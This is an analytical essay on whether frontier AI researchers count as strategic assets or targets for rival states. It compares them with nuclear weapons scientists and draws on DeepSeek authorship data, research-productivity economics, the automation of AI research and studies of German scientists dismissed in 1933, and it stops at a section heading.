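# AI researchers as strategic assets and targets in rivalry between states

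## Why a state might count researchers as part of its power

Governments have long treated some scientists as part of national strength. They have hired scientists from abroad, refused to let them leave, and at times captured or killed those who worked for rival states. Most of the well-known cases involve nuclear weapons. Lawyers and defence analysts now ask whether the same reasoning applies to frontier researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), whose work directly advances the most capable AI models.

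In June 2025 Israel killed at least nine Iranian nuclear scientists. On 1 July the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2025) argued in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* that leading AI experts had also become strategic assets, perhaps without realizing it, and that the United States had no clear strategy for protecting them. Whether he is right about their strategic importance depends on how much of a country's ability in AI comes from particular people, and how much from machines, documents and money that would remain if those people were gone.

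### Latent power and nuclear latency

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer distinguishes a state's armed forces from its latent power, meaning the resources, such as wealth, industry and skilled people, that it could turn into armed forces. He measures latent power roughly, by population and wealth, and for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries he estimates wealth from iron and steel output and energy use. By these measures, a brilliant physicist adds only one person to the population and one salary to national income, so they give a government no reason to make a special effort over her.

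The importance of individuals is clearer in a narrower idea, nuclear latency, the ability to build nuclear weapons without having built them. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, lists what a country needs for a bomb besides the will: enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, computing power, money, a test site, physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can run a very large construction project. Many states have got most of the way and stopped. The nuclear engineer Scott Kemp, interviewed in 2014 for MIT News' *3 Questions*, named Italy and Sweden among the countries that developed enrichment centrifuges on their own and never went on to build a weapon. He thought most such states seemed satisfied with having the option.

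Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, but a state keeps the option to build nuclear weapons only while it has engineers who know how, and they eventually retire. A state might disarm and rely on rebuilding its weapons in a crisis. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a warning to such states that weapons design can be terribly hard to relearn after a long absence.

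### Knowledge that documents do not hold

Relearning is hard because documents do not fully record tacit knowledge, the know-how that people carry and pass on by working together. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which nobody teaches a child with written instructions.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) examines whether the bomb depends on this kind of knowledge. The common view was that it does not, and that the bomb is here for good because the physics is public. The two sociologists checked that view against the history of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, and the record of how other countries got the bomb.

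Physicists badly underestimated the work required at Los Alamos. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, wrote that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of bomb design. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a colleague not to join because once the plutonium existed the rest would be easy. By 1945 the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of their work was engineering that the physicists had not foreseen and that could not be worked out from existing theory.

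Forty years after the first atomic bombs, nuclear weapon designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs could not replace judgment. One designer had tried to write down what designers know in a classified textbook and had given up. A new designer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than eighty. Another put the late-1980s figure at about seventy.

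Copying a weapon can take years even with a detailed design. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. With that description and Stalin's full backing, Soviet scientists still took four years to build their version, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent the original. Part of the delay came from having to create a nuclear industry in a country that the war had wrecked. But the project's leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that his people also had to repeat the American calculations and experiments. According to American officials, Pakistan later received a tested design from China and still needed several years to master it.

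The sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi argued from this that the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb. If all design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the last people with the skill would die without having taught anyone. The documents would survive, but a later government that wanted the bomb would have to go through something like the original process of invention, which is slow and which other states might notice in time. Mackenzie and Spinardi made this argument to newspaper readers in 1995 in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, writing that the knowledge is embodied in people and is lost if they die without successors.

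MacKenzie and Spinardi were careful to limit their claim. Everybody would still know that a bomb is possible, which had been the great uncertainty in 1942. Civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons work would preserve some of the relevant skills, and a crude device might need much less skill than the refined weapons their interviewees had spent careers on. Some of those interviewees were also opposing a ban on nuclear testing at the time, which gave them a strong reason to describe their own judgment as irreplaceable. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either. That supports their claim but does not show how large the role is. Dennis seems about right that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons program fail more often, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it.

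### Small teams, ordinary teams and well-run teams

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) gives reason to doubt that nuclear experts are a rare asset. Kemp reviewed the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could build the basic machine, a 1960s design, without foreign help. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its peak. With centrifuges, Kemp wrote, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year.

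Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s test of the same idea in weapon design, run by the Livermore weapons laboratory in California. Livermore picked three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons and asked them for a credible design, which they produced using only unclassified material.

These cases suggest that an engineer's value to a state depends on how many others could do the same job. If almost any country can find a few dozen people with the necessary skills, no particular one of them is worth much to the state, and even a whole small team can be replaced.

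The two bodies of evidence do not quite contradict each other, however. Kemp is writing about enriching uranium, while MacKenzie and Spinardi studied the design and manufacture of the weapon. The three Livermore physicists worked on paper, and neither Los Alamos nor the Soviet program got stuck at that stage.

Kemp does think it is still hard for a state to know how to run a research program. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, wrote a book about this, *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). It starts from a puzzle that McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) summarize in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*. All seven states that tried to build the bomb between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, taking seven years on average. Ten have tried since 1970, and only three have succeeded, with the average time rising to seventeen years, even though the technology had become easier.

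Hymans argues that programs succeed or fail because of how they are managed. They do well where leaders give scientists enough resources, let them control their own work and motivate them by appealing to nationalism, and they do badly where a ruler keeps interfering. China is his main success story. A Carnegie Endowment review of the book (2013) credits China's success to the organizational "genius" of Nie Rongzhen, who had the freedom to make good use of his scientists' nationalism and professionalism.

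The reviewers in the roundtable admired the book but questioned parts of its argument. Matthew Fuhrmann observed that the Soviet Union had the kind of personalized regime that Hymans expects to fail, yet ran the second most efficient bomb program in history. Gaurav Kampani pointed out that Saddam Hussein left his nuclear scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they achieved very little. Kampani thinks Hymans gave too little attention to Iraq's shortage of technical manpower and its weak industry. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly cite a judgment that the Iraqi program's great weakness was a lack of skilled personnel, despite all the equipment it had bought.

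A state needs skilled people, but good management determines whether it gets any use out of them. A government listing valuable scientists should therefore worry less about the most famous one and more about the trained group around that person and whoever keeps the group working together, who may not be a scientist.

### What a state can do about a scientist

A government that has decided a scientist matters can do four things:

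- attract: bring the person in from abroad with money, a post, a laboratory or a passport
- retain: keep the people it already has, by treating them well or by refusing to let them go
- deny: keep a person's skills from a rival, for example by forbidding its citizens to work for foreign firms
- harm: threaten, injure, imprison or kill

*The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (Rehman 2025), an advocacy piece by a political scientist at the research organization RAND, sorts American options for AI talent into preserving it at home, capturing it abroad and targeting an adversary's. The third category ranges from visas for Russian programmers to the 1944 American plan to shoot the German physicist Werner Heisenberg if he seemed close to an atomic bomb. These measures need separate terms, because an emigrant with a visa has usually agreed to move and can return home.

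One act often serves two of these purposes. Hiring a rival's scientist also denies her to the rival. Capturing a scientist takes him from one side and may put him to work for the other. Expelling a scientist can likewise weaken the state that does it and strengthen a rival. Rehman recounts how the United States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen in 1955 after a false accusation of espionage, and how he went on to found China's missile program. A scientist's own government can also do the harm. Frazier cites the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, whom Soviet officials seized in 1940 and who never appeared in public again.

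Gaining or losing a researcher can change the balance between two states only if the researcher has few substitutes, has knowledge that isn't written down, and has skills that take a long time to teach a successor. If there are many substitutes, someone else can quickly take over the work. If the knowledge is in a manual, a successor can read it, and a rival is better off stealing the manual than recruiting its author. If training a successor takes six months, the most that either state can gain or lose is about six months of progress.

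American weapons designers met all three conditions. With a pool of fifty designers and a training time of ten years, the country would have lost a fifth of its capacity if it had suddenly lost ten of them, and recruits hired the next day would have needed a decade to replace them. Half-trained juniors would have filled the gap somewhat sooner. Kemp's centrifuge engineers fail at least the first condition.

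Even when the conditions hold, a state that hires or kills one designer gains or destroys less than the person's reputation suggests. Designers' judgment turned out to be partly collective, since senior colleagues reviewed every proposal and no single person held the whole of it. The conditions also weaken over time, so somebody with rare know-how is most valuable early on, before colleagues have standardized it. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine that any laboratory could buy.

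### From nuclear scientists to AI researchers

Frazier names five inputs to AI progress: computing power, data, algorithms, energy and talent. The United States, he argues, protects computing power with export controls, data and algorithms with cybersecurity and trade-secret law, and energy with long-standing defences around power plants and transmission lines. It has nothing comparable for talent. AI experts, like nuclear scientists, are few and have great military value. Because states have a history of targeting such people, he concludes that America's adversaries probably already have lists of AI experts to target.

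The weak point in Frazier's argument is "few in number", which he supports largely with prices, such as reported signing bonuses of $100 million and the billions that one start-up raised with almost nothing to show publicly. Such prices reflect what a company will pay to get ahead of other companies, not how long a country would be set back if the person left. Most of the people he lists are also founders or executives. Losing one might lead to lost contracts and frighten investors, as he says, but that is different from losing know-how that nobody else has. His head count of about 200 researchers behind the Chinese company DeepSeek is better evidence of scarcity.

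Frazier concedes several differences between nuclear scientists and AI experts. Nuclear scientists typically work for the state, and only on weapons, while AI experts mostly work for private companies, on products with both commercial and military uses. AI's military value is also less widely understood than that of nuclear weapons. The first two differences seriously weaken the comparison, though Frazier treats them as qualifications. A government cannot simply assign a private employee to a project, and may not know which employees matter. Dual-use work also makes an expert's legal status less clear. Frazier says it is unclear whether AI experts count as civilians under the laws of war, and that the answer depends on the circumstances.

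Unlike nuclear weapons, AI models can be copied, a difference he leaves out. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it without contacting the people who made it. The Soviet Union still needed years of work after receiving Fuchs's description, whereas a stolen set of weights is a finished product. A state that wants today's capabilities can therefore steal weights instead of recruiting researchers. Theft is a poorer substitute for a state that wants to train the next model, because the weights don't include a record of the choices and failed experiments behind them, which researchers may still remember.

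Many developers also give their models away. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, on the limits of comparing nuclear weapons with artificial superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field), attributes recent advances, including DeepSeek's, largely to the open release of such models. The Manhattan Project's scientists, by contrast, worked in isolation imposed by the state. Every open model or published method makes some knowledge available beyond the people who developed it, which weakens the second of the three conditions. The essay also cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has argued that with broadly useful technologies such as electricity, a country's ability to adopt the invention at scale often matters more than having invented it. If AI follows that pattern, a state's power will depend less on a few hundred frontier researchers and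 more on the far larger number of competent engineers who put AI to use.

The analogy still applies, but only to people who know how to produce the next generation of models and have not published their methods.

### Securitization and the security dilemma

Governments act without waiting for careful estimates of how replaceable anyone is, and the idea of securitization, from the study of international relations, helps explain why. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, uses the word for treating a matter as a threat to national survival, which justifies measures that would otherwise be refused. Somebody with standing must declare that survival is at stake, and until an audience accepts the claim, it is only an attempt at securitization. The theory concerns what people become willing to do once they believe in the threat, whether or not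 it is real. Rehman's essay is a good example of an attempt. He describes an "increasingly existential struggle" for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and on that basis favours barring American citizens from working for Chinese AI companies. He adds that if a rival were clearly pulling ahead, American officials might reluctantly have to revisit precedents such as the Heisenberg plot. Few readers would consider either measure for experts in online advertising, although some of them have much the same training.

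The security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe and provoke a response, even if neither side wants a conflict. Robert Jervis gave the best-known analysis of it in a 1978 article, "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma". He argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when states cannot tell each other's defensive steps from offensive ones. Measures aimed at scientists are hard to tell apart in this way. Recruiting a foreign researcher strengthens one country and weakens another, whatever the recruiter intended. Guards and travel restrictions may be only protective, but to a foreign intelligence service they look like confirmation that the person's work has military importance. AI makes the problem worse because progress is difficult to see from outside. In 1949 American and British aircraft collected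 radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test on paper filters, and even then some officials in Washington did not believe it had happened. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that there will be no comparable way to detect advanced AI. A government that cannot measure what a rival's researchers have achieved has to guess, and one of the few things it can observe is how closely the rival guards them.

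## DeepSeek's team and the scarcity of frontier AI researchers

DeepSeek is a leading AI company whose team outsiders can study, because its papers list the people who worked on them. It started in 2023, and in January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. American technology shares fell sharply. Three months later, Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people listed on DeepSeek's papers for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. Frazier's head count for DeepSeek comes from this study.

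### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 people named in the five research papers DeepSeek had published by February 2025. They used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of publications and their authors' institutions, and found profiles for 211 people and affiliations for 201. Of these 201, 111 (55%) had never had an affiliation outside China, while 49 (about a quarter) had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes a team educated entirely in China. That is an overstatement, but only a slight one, because 31 of the 49 had spent just one year in the United States.

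The figure of 49 is unreliable. A catalogue that matches people by name can confuse one researcher's career with another's, and many Chinese researchers share names. The study's list of American institutions includes a children's hospital and the drug company Pfizer, which are unlikely places to find people who train language models. The study also lists DeepSeek's founder among those who moved back and forth between the two countries, but China AI Map, an anonymous online tracker, found no American laboratory in his career.

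Not everyone listed on the papers was a researcher. The paper on V3, the model R1 was built on, lists 197 authors, and DeepSeek credited 148 of them with research and engineering alone. Most of the others labelled data or worked in business and compliance. Only 31 people appear on all five papers. Zegart and Johnston call them the Key Team. They found affiliations for 28 of them, eight of whom had American ties.

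In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added two newer papers. The number of authors had grown to 356, of whom 80 had some American affiliation. Among those with known affiliations, the share with purely Chinese careers had barely changed, at 53.5%. The 31 people credited on all five earlier papers were also credited on both new ones, so the core of the team seems to have stayed together, although an author list does not show who still works at the company. DeepSeek also added more than a hundred new contributors in about a year.

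### Would holding back fifty people have delayed DeepSeek?

Frazier reasoned that if only 200 people did the work and about 50 of them had been in the United States, the American government could have delayed DeepSeek by monitoring those 50 and impeding their return to China. He used the example to illustrate how much depends on a tiny group, and did not endorse the idea.

The delay looks small given the study's own figures. Fifteen of the 49 researchers still had an American affiliation in 2025, so at most 34 had gone back for good. The 49 had passed through 65 American institutions in 26 states, with no more than three at any one institution. Officials would have had to pick them out from a very large number of Chinese students and visitors, in most cases probably before DeepSeek existed. The only workable policy would have been to hold back everyone like them, and most of those people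 never worked for DeepSeek.

In Frazier's favour, the 49 were better established than their colleagues, with a median of 565 citations compared with 249 for all the authors. Losing them would therefore have done more damage than their number suggests. But 20 of the 28 Key Team members whose careers are known had no American ties, so American border officials could not have influenced where they worked.

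Zegart and Johnston drew a different lesson, that the United States trains researchers and then fails to keep them. Their data cannot support this because the sample contains only people who went on to write papers for a Chinese company. Most of those who had been in America would therefore be expected to end up in China. The sample omits, for example, a classmate who took a job in California and stayed there. Measuring retention requires starting with people in the United States and tracking where they went.

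### Counting top researchers

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, tracked where researchers worked over time. It counts researchers as "top" if they had a paper at NeurIPS, perhaps the most prestigious AI conference, which accepts about a fifth of submissions. Its sample came from an earlier Paulson Institute study, which drew 175 papers at random from the 2019 conference and recorded their 675 authors. Of these, 100 had first degrees from Chinese universities and were working or studying at American institutions. By 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

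That is a high rate of retention, but the ten who left were unusually important. Two founded companies, and one of these, Moonshot AI, makes the Kimi models, which are among the best that anyone can download. A country that loses 10% of a group can lose much more or much less than 10% of what the group would have achieved.

The United States has done less well at attracting new people. In the 2019 sample, 59% of authors worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. When the Paulson Institute repeated the study for 2022, the shares were 42% and 28%. American organizations still depended heavily on graduates of Chinese universities, who made up 38% of their top researchers in 2022, according to the Paulson finding cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. China's limits on foreign travel by AI researchers, discussed in the Australian Institute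 of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, may further reduce the number who move to the United States.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a far looser definition. Its "top AI authors and inventors" are people outside China whom a data company identified from their papers, data or models, and the United States alone has 220,520 of them. The report's headline finding is that the number moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. However, the mobility data behind it appear to be net flows, meaning arrivals minus departures. The American net flow fell from a rolling average of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Either fewer arrivals or more departures could produce such a fall. The dataset also leaves out researchers in China, so it is a poor guide to movement between the two rivals.

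Counts of conference papers depend on how the analyst divides credit. South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports on an analysis of more than 5,000 papers at ICLR, another leading conference, held in April 2026. When every institution received full credit for each paper its people worked on, mainland China had about 44% of the total among the top 50 institutions and the United States about 32%. When the analyst split the credit for each paper among its institutions, China had 28.1% and the United States 28.3%. An author's institution is not always clear either. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) found that a growing number of NeurIPS authors hold university and company posts at the same time.

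None of these measures counts frontier researchers. Stanford HAI reports that companies produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, and that developers disclose least about the most capable ones. Someone with valuable unpublished knowledge of how to train such a model may have no recent papers. The conference counts are better evidence of how many people could learn to do frontier work than of how many do it now.

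### What pay offers show

Frazier's other evidence of scarcity is pay. His most striking figure, the $100 million signing bonuses that Meta reportedly offered OpenAI staff, comes from OpenAI's chief executive, whose staff Meta was recruiting. It also describes offers, which people may have turned down.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. A $100 million bonus, if that figure is right, is 0.2% of that amount. A researcher would justify the bonus if her choices made the machines 0.2% more productive for a single year than the next candidate's would. In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen described how small differences in skill produce enormous differences in pay when one person's work applies on a huge scale.

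A company may also pay to weaken a competitor or to impress investors. The payment supports Frazier's case only if it is for tacit knowledge that the recruit gained at her last job. Epoch AI found that sales and related work was the largest category of job openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which does not suggest that researchers are their main shortage. However, an advertisement shows only that a company wants to hire someone, not how hard that person is to find.

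### How much progress a lost researcher costs

A simple formula from economics gives a rough size for the loss:

progress = (researchers)^a × (compute)^(1−a)

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of researchers relative to compute (computing power). If a company loses 10% of its researchers but keeps all its compute, progress falls to 0.9^a of its previous level. That is a drop of about 3% if a = 0.3 and about 7% if a = 0.7.

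The same calculation applies to Frazier's case. Losing 49 of its 201 people would have slowed DeepSeek by about 8% with a = 0.3, or 18% with a = 0.7. R1 came out roughly eighteen months after the company started, so the same work would have taken between one and a half and four months longer. This generously assumes that the United States kept all 49 and that DeepSeek hired nobody to replace them.

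If a company divides its budget sensibly, *a* is roughly the share of research spending that goes to staff. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7, because staff account for about 70% of research and development spending generally. Frontier AI companies spend far more on machines. Even if only $10 billion of OpenAI's $50 billion went to research, the company would have to spend over $23 billion a year on research staff to reach a 70% share. A value near 0.3 seems more likely.

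The formula's most obvious fault is that it treats all researchers as identical. If the best ten people in a team of 100 do half the useful work, losing them would cut progress by 19% with a = 0.3 and by 38% with a = 0.7. Losing ten of the other ninety would cut it by 2% and 4%. Zegart and Johnston's citation counts give some evidence of how unequal real teams are. OpenAI's o1 authors averaged 4,403 citations with a median of 338, so a few very well-known people account for most of the total. DeepSeek's authors were less lopsided, with an average of 1,059 and a median of 249. However, citations reflect past work and reputation, and may be a poor guide to who is useful now. The German university departments that lost scientists in 1933 offer a more direct test of what happens when the best people leave.

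The formula also fixes how easily machines can make up for missing people. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which here is always 1. If it were higher, a company short of people could largely get by with more machines, while near zero each would be useless without the other, like lorries and drivers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and staff from the wages, headcounts and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing. Raw computing power had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had responded by using far more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. But the largest models had grown so fast that a single experiment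 near that size became more expensive relative to staff. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead, the estimate was about zero. They do not claim to know which version is right. They had only 27 yearly observations, and they took the ratio of research to training compute from one report about OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every company and year.

With equal weights on people and machines, losing a tenth of the staff reduces progress by about 5% whether the elasticity is 1 or 2.58. The elasticity makes a large difference only when losses are very large. If nine in ten researchers were lost, progress would fall by 68% with an elasticity of 1 and by 54% with an elasticity of 2.58.

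An elasticity of zero makes far more difference. If a tenth of its researchers left, a company with more ideas than machines to test them on would lose nothing, while a company with machines idle for lack of people would lose the full 10%. Sheehan and Zhuang note that American companies have much better access to advanced chips than Chinese ones, so DeepSeek was probably closer to the first kind. If so, even the estimate of one and a half to four months is too high. Economists have not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper from October, does not model the limit that experiments may impose and leaves it to future research.

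### What automation changes

AI models now do part of AI researchers' work. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put the share for September at over 90%. Writing code is the easier part of the job to hand over, but Anthropic has also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

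The company tested research judgment more directly by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The news site gentic.news reports that the best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

Epoch AI's November 2026 results, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, are much less favorable. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. The two results are compatible, since models in Anthropic's test had to make one good decision inside a project that a person had already set up, while those in Epoch's had to do the whole piece of work.

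Anthropic's figures also suggest that something other than the output of individual researchers limits the pace of research. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, which gentic.news also reports, the median answer was that Claude raised a person's output about fourfold. Yet in August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company did not believe that its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI. The staff may overestimate how much Claude helps them. Or a shortage of computing power, or of people who can tell which experiments are worth running, may keep the extra output from speeding up research.

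All this could mean that fewer people will matter. If models can choose research directions as well as carry them out, a state's strength in AI will depend on its chips and the weights of its best model. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI systems build their successors and only computing power limits the pace. In the formula, a would fall towards zero. Automation may also turn tacit knowledge into documents that a spy can copy, since an AI agent's failed experiments leave logs.

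AI systems could instead make the few people who direct them matter more. Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one where people still set the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000. One departure would then remove a hundredth of the company's human judgment instead of a ten-thousandth. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

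At the end of 2026 the evidence favours the second reading. The models are weakest at judgment, which the researchers directing them supply. Latent Space reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist described the model as the automated research intern he had wanted, and an intern needs a supervisor. But a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, even by the company's own reckoning, means this may not last. A government that spends five years recruiting or training people to direct AI research could find that it no longer needs them.

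### Ding's case for ordinary engineers

These estimates matter most if a country's power depends on inventing technologies first. Jeffrey Ding, whom the Modern War Institute essay cites, argues at length in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that widespread adoption matters more. A technology such as electricity or computing raises a country's productivity only after firms in many industries have reorganized their work around it, which takes decades. The country that manages this best has a large supply of competently trained engineers. Ding calls the schools, training and professional standards that produce them "skill infrastructure".

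Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the best chemists in the world and dominated the new dye industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. He attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardized manufacturing through one American industry after another, which relied on large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it never did because the United States trained far more people who could put computers to use across the economy.

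The use of open AI models already fits his account. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American start-ups build their products on Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen models. These start-ups therefore benefit from the work of Chinese researchers whom the United States never managed to recruit.

There are two good reasons to doubt that the pattern will hold for AI. First, an intelligence agency needs only one very capable model and a small staff to break into a rival's networks. It doesn't have to wait for dentists and shipping firms to adopt AI. Second, no earlier technology could do the engineers' work. If AI can supply the skills needed to adopt AI, a shortage of trained people will hold a country back less than it did in Ding's cases. And if AI can speed up AI research, being first may be worth more than it was with electricity.

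Ding is probably right about economic strength over decades, but the case for treating frontier researchers as strategic assets concerns a much shorter period. A government that expects a lead of a few months to be decisive will value these researchers far more than one that expects AI to spread slowly, as new technologies usually do.

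## German scientists, dismissed in 1933 and taken by the victors in 1945

In 1933 Germany's new Nazi government began dismissing scientists it considered Jewish or politically unreliable, and many of them rebuilt their careers in Britain and the United States. In 1945 and 1946 the countries that had defeated Germany took away many of the scientists who had stayed.

Economists have studied the dismissals closely because they resemble an experiment. Researchers usually leave a laboratory because of something like a better offer or a failing project, so any later decline in its work may have begun before they left. In 1933 the government dismissed people for their ancestry or politics, regardless of the quality of their research. Some departments lost much of their staff and others lost nobody, so economists can compare them.

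### The dismissals

Most German professors were civil servants. A law of 7 April 1933 removed civil servants who had even one Jewish grandparent, or whose politics the government distrusted. It spared people who had held their posts since 1914, or had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. The government withdrew these exemptions in 1935. The Nobel laureates James Franck and Fritz Haber could have stayed a little longer but chose to leave.

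By the end of 1934, German universities had lost about 15% of their researchers. The economist Fabian Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, puts the losses at 13.6% of physicists, 13.1% of chemists and 18.3% of mathematicians, and shows that these scientists were often among the best in their fields. The University of Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians.

### Losing people and losing buildings

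Allied bombing later destroyed buildings at some of the same universities. In *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), Waldinger used the dismissals and the bombing to test whether a science department depends more on its people or its buildings. He compared departments that lost many scientists with those that lost few, and heavily bombed departments with lightly bombed ones. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments typically differ), and the reduction persisted for decades. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect faded.

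In the formula for research progress above, a ratio of four to one between people and physical capital means that a = 0.8, against about 0.3 for a frontier AI company. The German figure is rough and probably too high. The dismissed scientists were better than average, so losing a tenth of the staff meant losing more than a tenth of the talent, and mathematicians can work without most of the buildings. But the gap between 0.8 and 0.3 is wide enough to suggest that losing the same share of its staff would hurt an AI company much less than it hurt a German physics department.

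The damage lasted because departments that had lost good scientists went on to appoint weaker ones. Losing the most eminent people did the most harm. West Germany could rebuild a laboratory in a few years, but most of the scientists who had left never came back.

### The colleagues who stayed

Waldinger found that the remaining physicists did not do worse after losing their best colleagues. He followed every physicist, chemist and mathematician at Germany's 33 universities from 1925 to 1938, and compared those whose departments had suffered dismissals with those whose departments had not. He found no difference in how their productivity changed. The result held when he counted only colleagues in the same specialty, so that a theoretical physicist's peers were the other theorists in the department. The published version, *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012), adds that even very distinguished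 scientists had no effect on their colleagues' productivity.

Losing a co-author did reduce a scientist's productivity. In the 2009 draft, losing one of average quality reduced it by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, and losing a better one reduced it further. The draft counted only partnerships from the previous four years, many of them between people in different cities. The abstract of the published version does not mention co-authors, so these percentages deserve less confidence than the finding on departments.

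In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) found a similar effect in modern medicine. They identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, and the medical school faculty who had written papers with them, 5,267 pairs in all. They matched each surviving co-author with a similar scientist whose eminent co-author had not died. After the death, the survivors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% relative to the matched group and did not recover.

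Co-authors who worked on the topics closest to the star's lost the most. Those who had worked with well-connected stars, who could have helped with introductions and grants, lost no more than the others. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the survivors had lost a source of ideas. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, reached a compatible result from 63 sudden deaths and 9,263 pairs. High-quality output fell significantly only among co-authors whose expertise was close to that of the scientist who had died.

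A leading scientist's death may hurt collaborators without slowing the field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin counted papers in the narrow subfields where 452 leading life scientists had been working when they died. Relative to similar subfields, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers, and outsiders made up the whole loss within five years. The outsiders' extra papers drew on ideas from elsewhere and were unusually likely to be highly cited. Apparently few outsiders had wanted to compete with these scientists while they were alive.

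This is discouraging for a state that hopes to slow a rival by removing its best scientist. But the newcomers can be anywhere in the world, so the subfield may recover in another country, which does little to help the one that lost the scientist.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from universities, while frontier AI research takes place mostly in companies. A Cato Institute research brief describes a study by Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021) of 655 German firms listed on the Berlin stock exchange. The average firm that had employed Jewish senior managers in 1932 had to refill 22% of its senior posts. Its share price fell by about 10% relative to firms that had employed none, and had not recovered by 1943. Prices fell only at firms where the Jewish managers had accounted for a large share of senior management's university education or connections to other firms, so experience alone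 was apparently easier to replace. The study covers managers rather than researchers, but it shows that private companies can also fail to replace highly qualified people for a decade.

### What the United States gained
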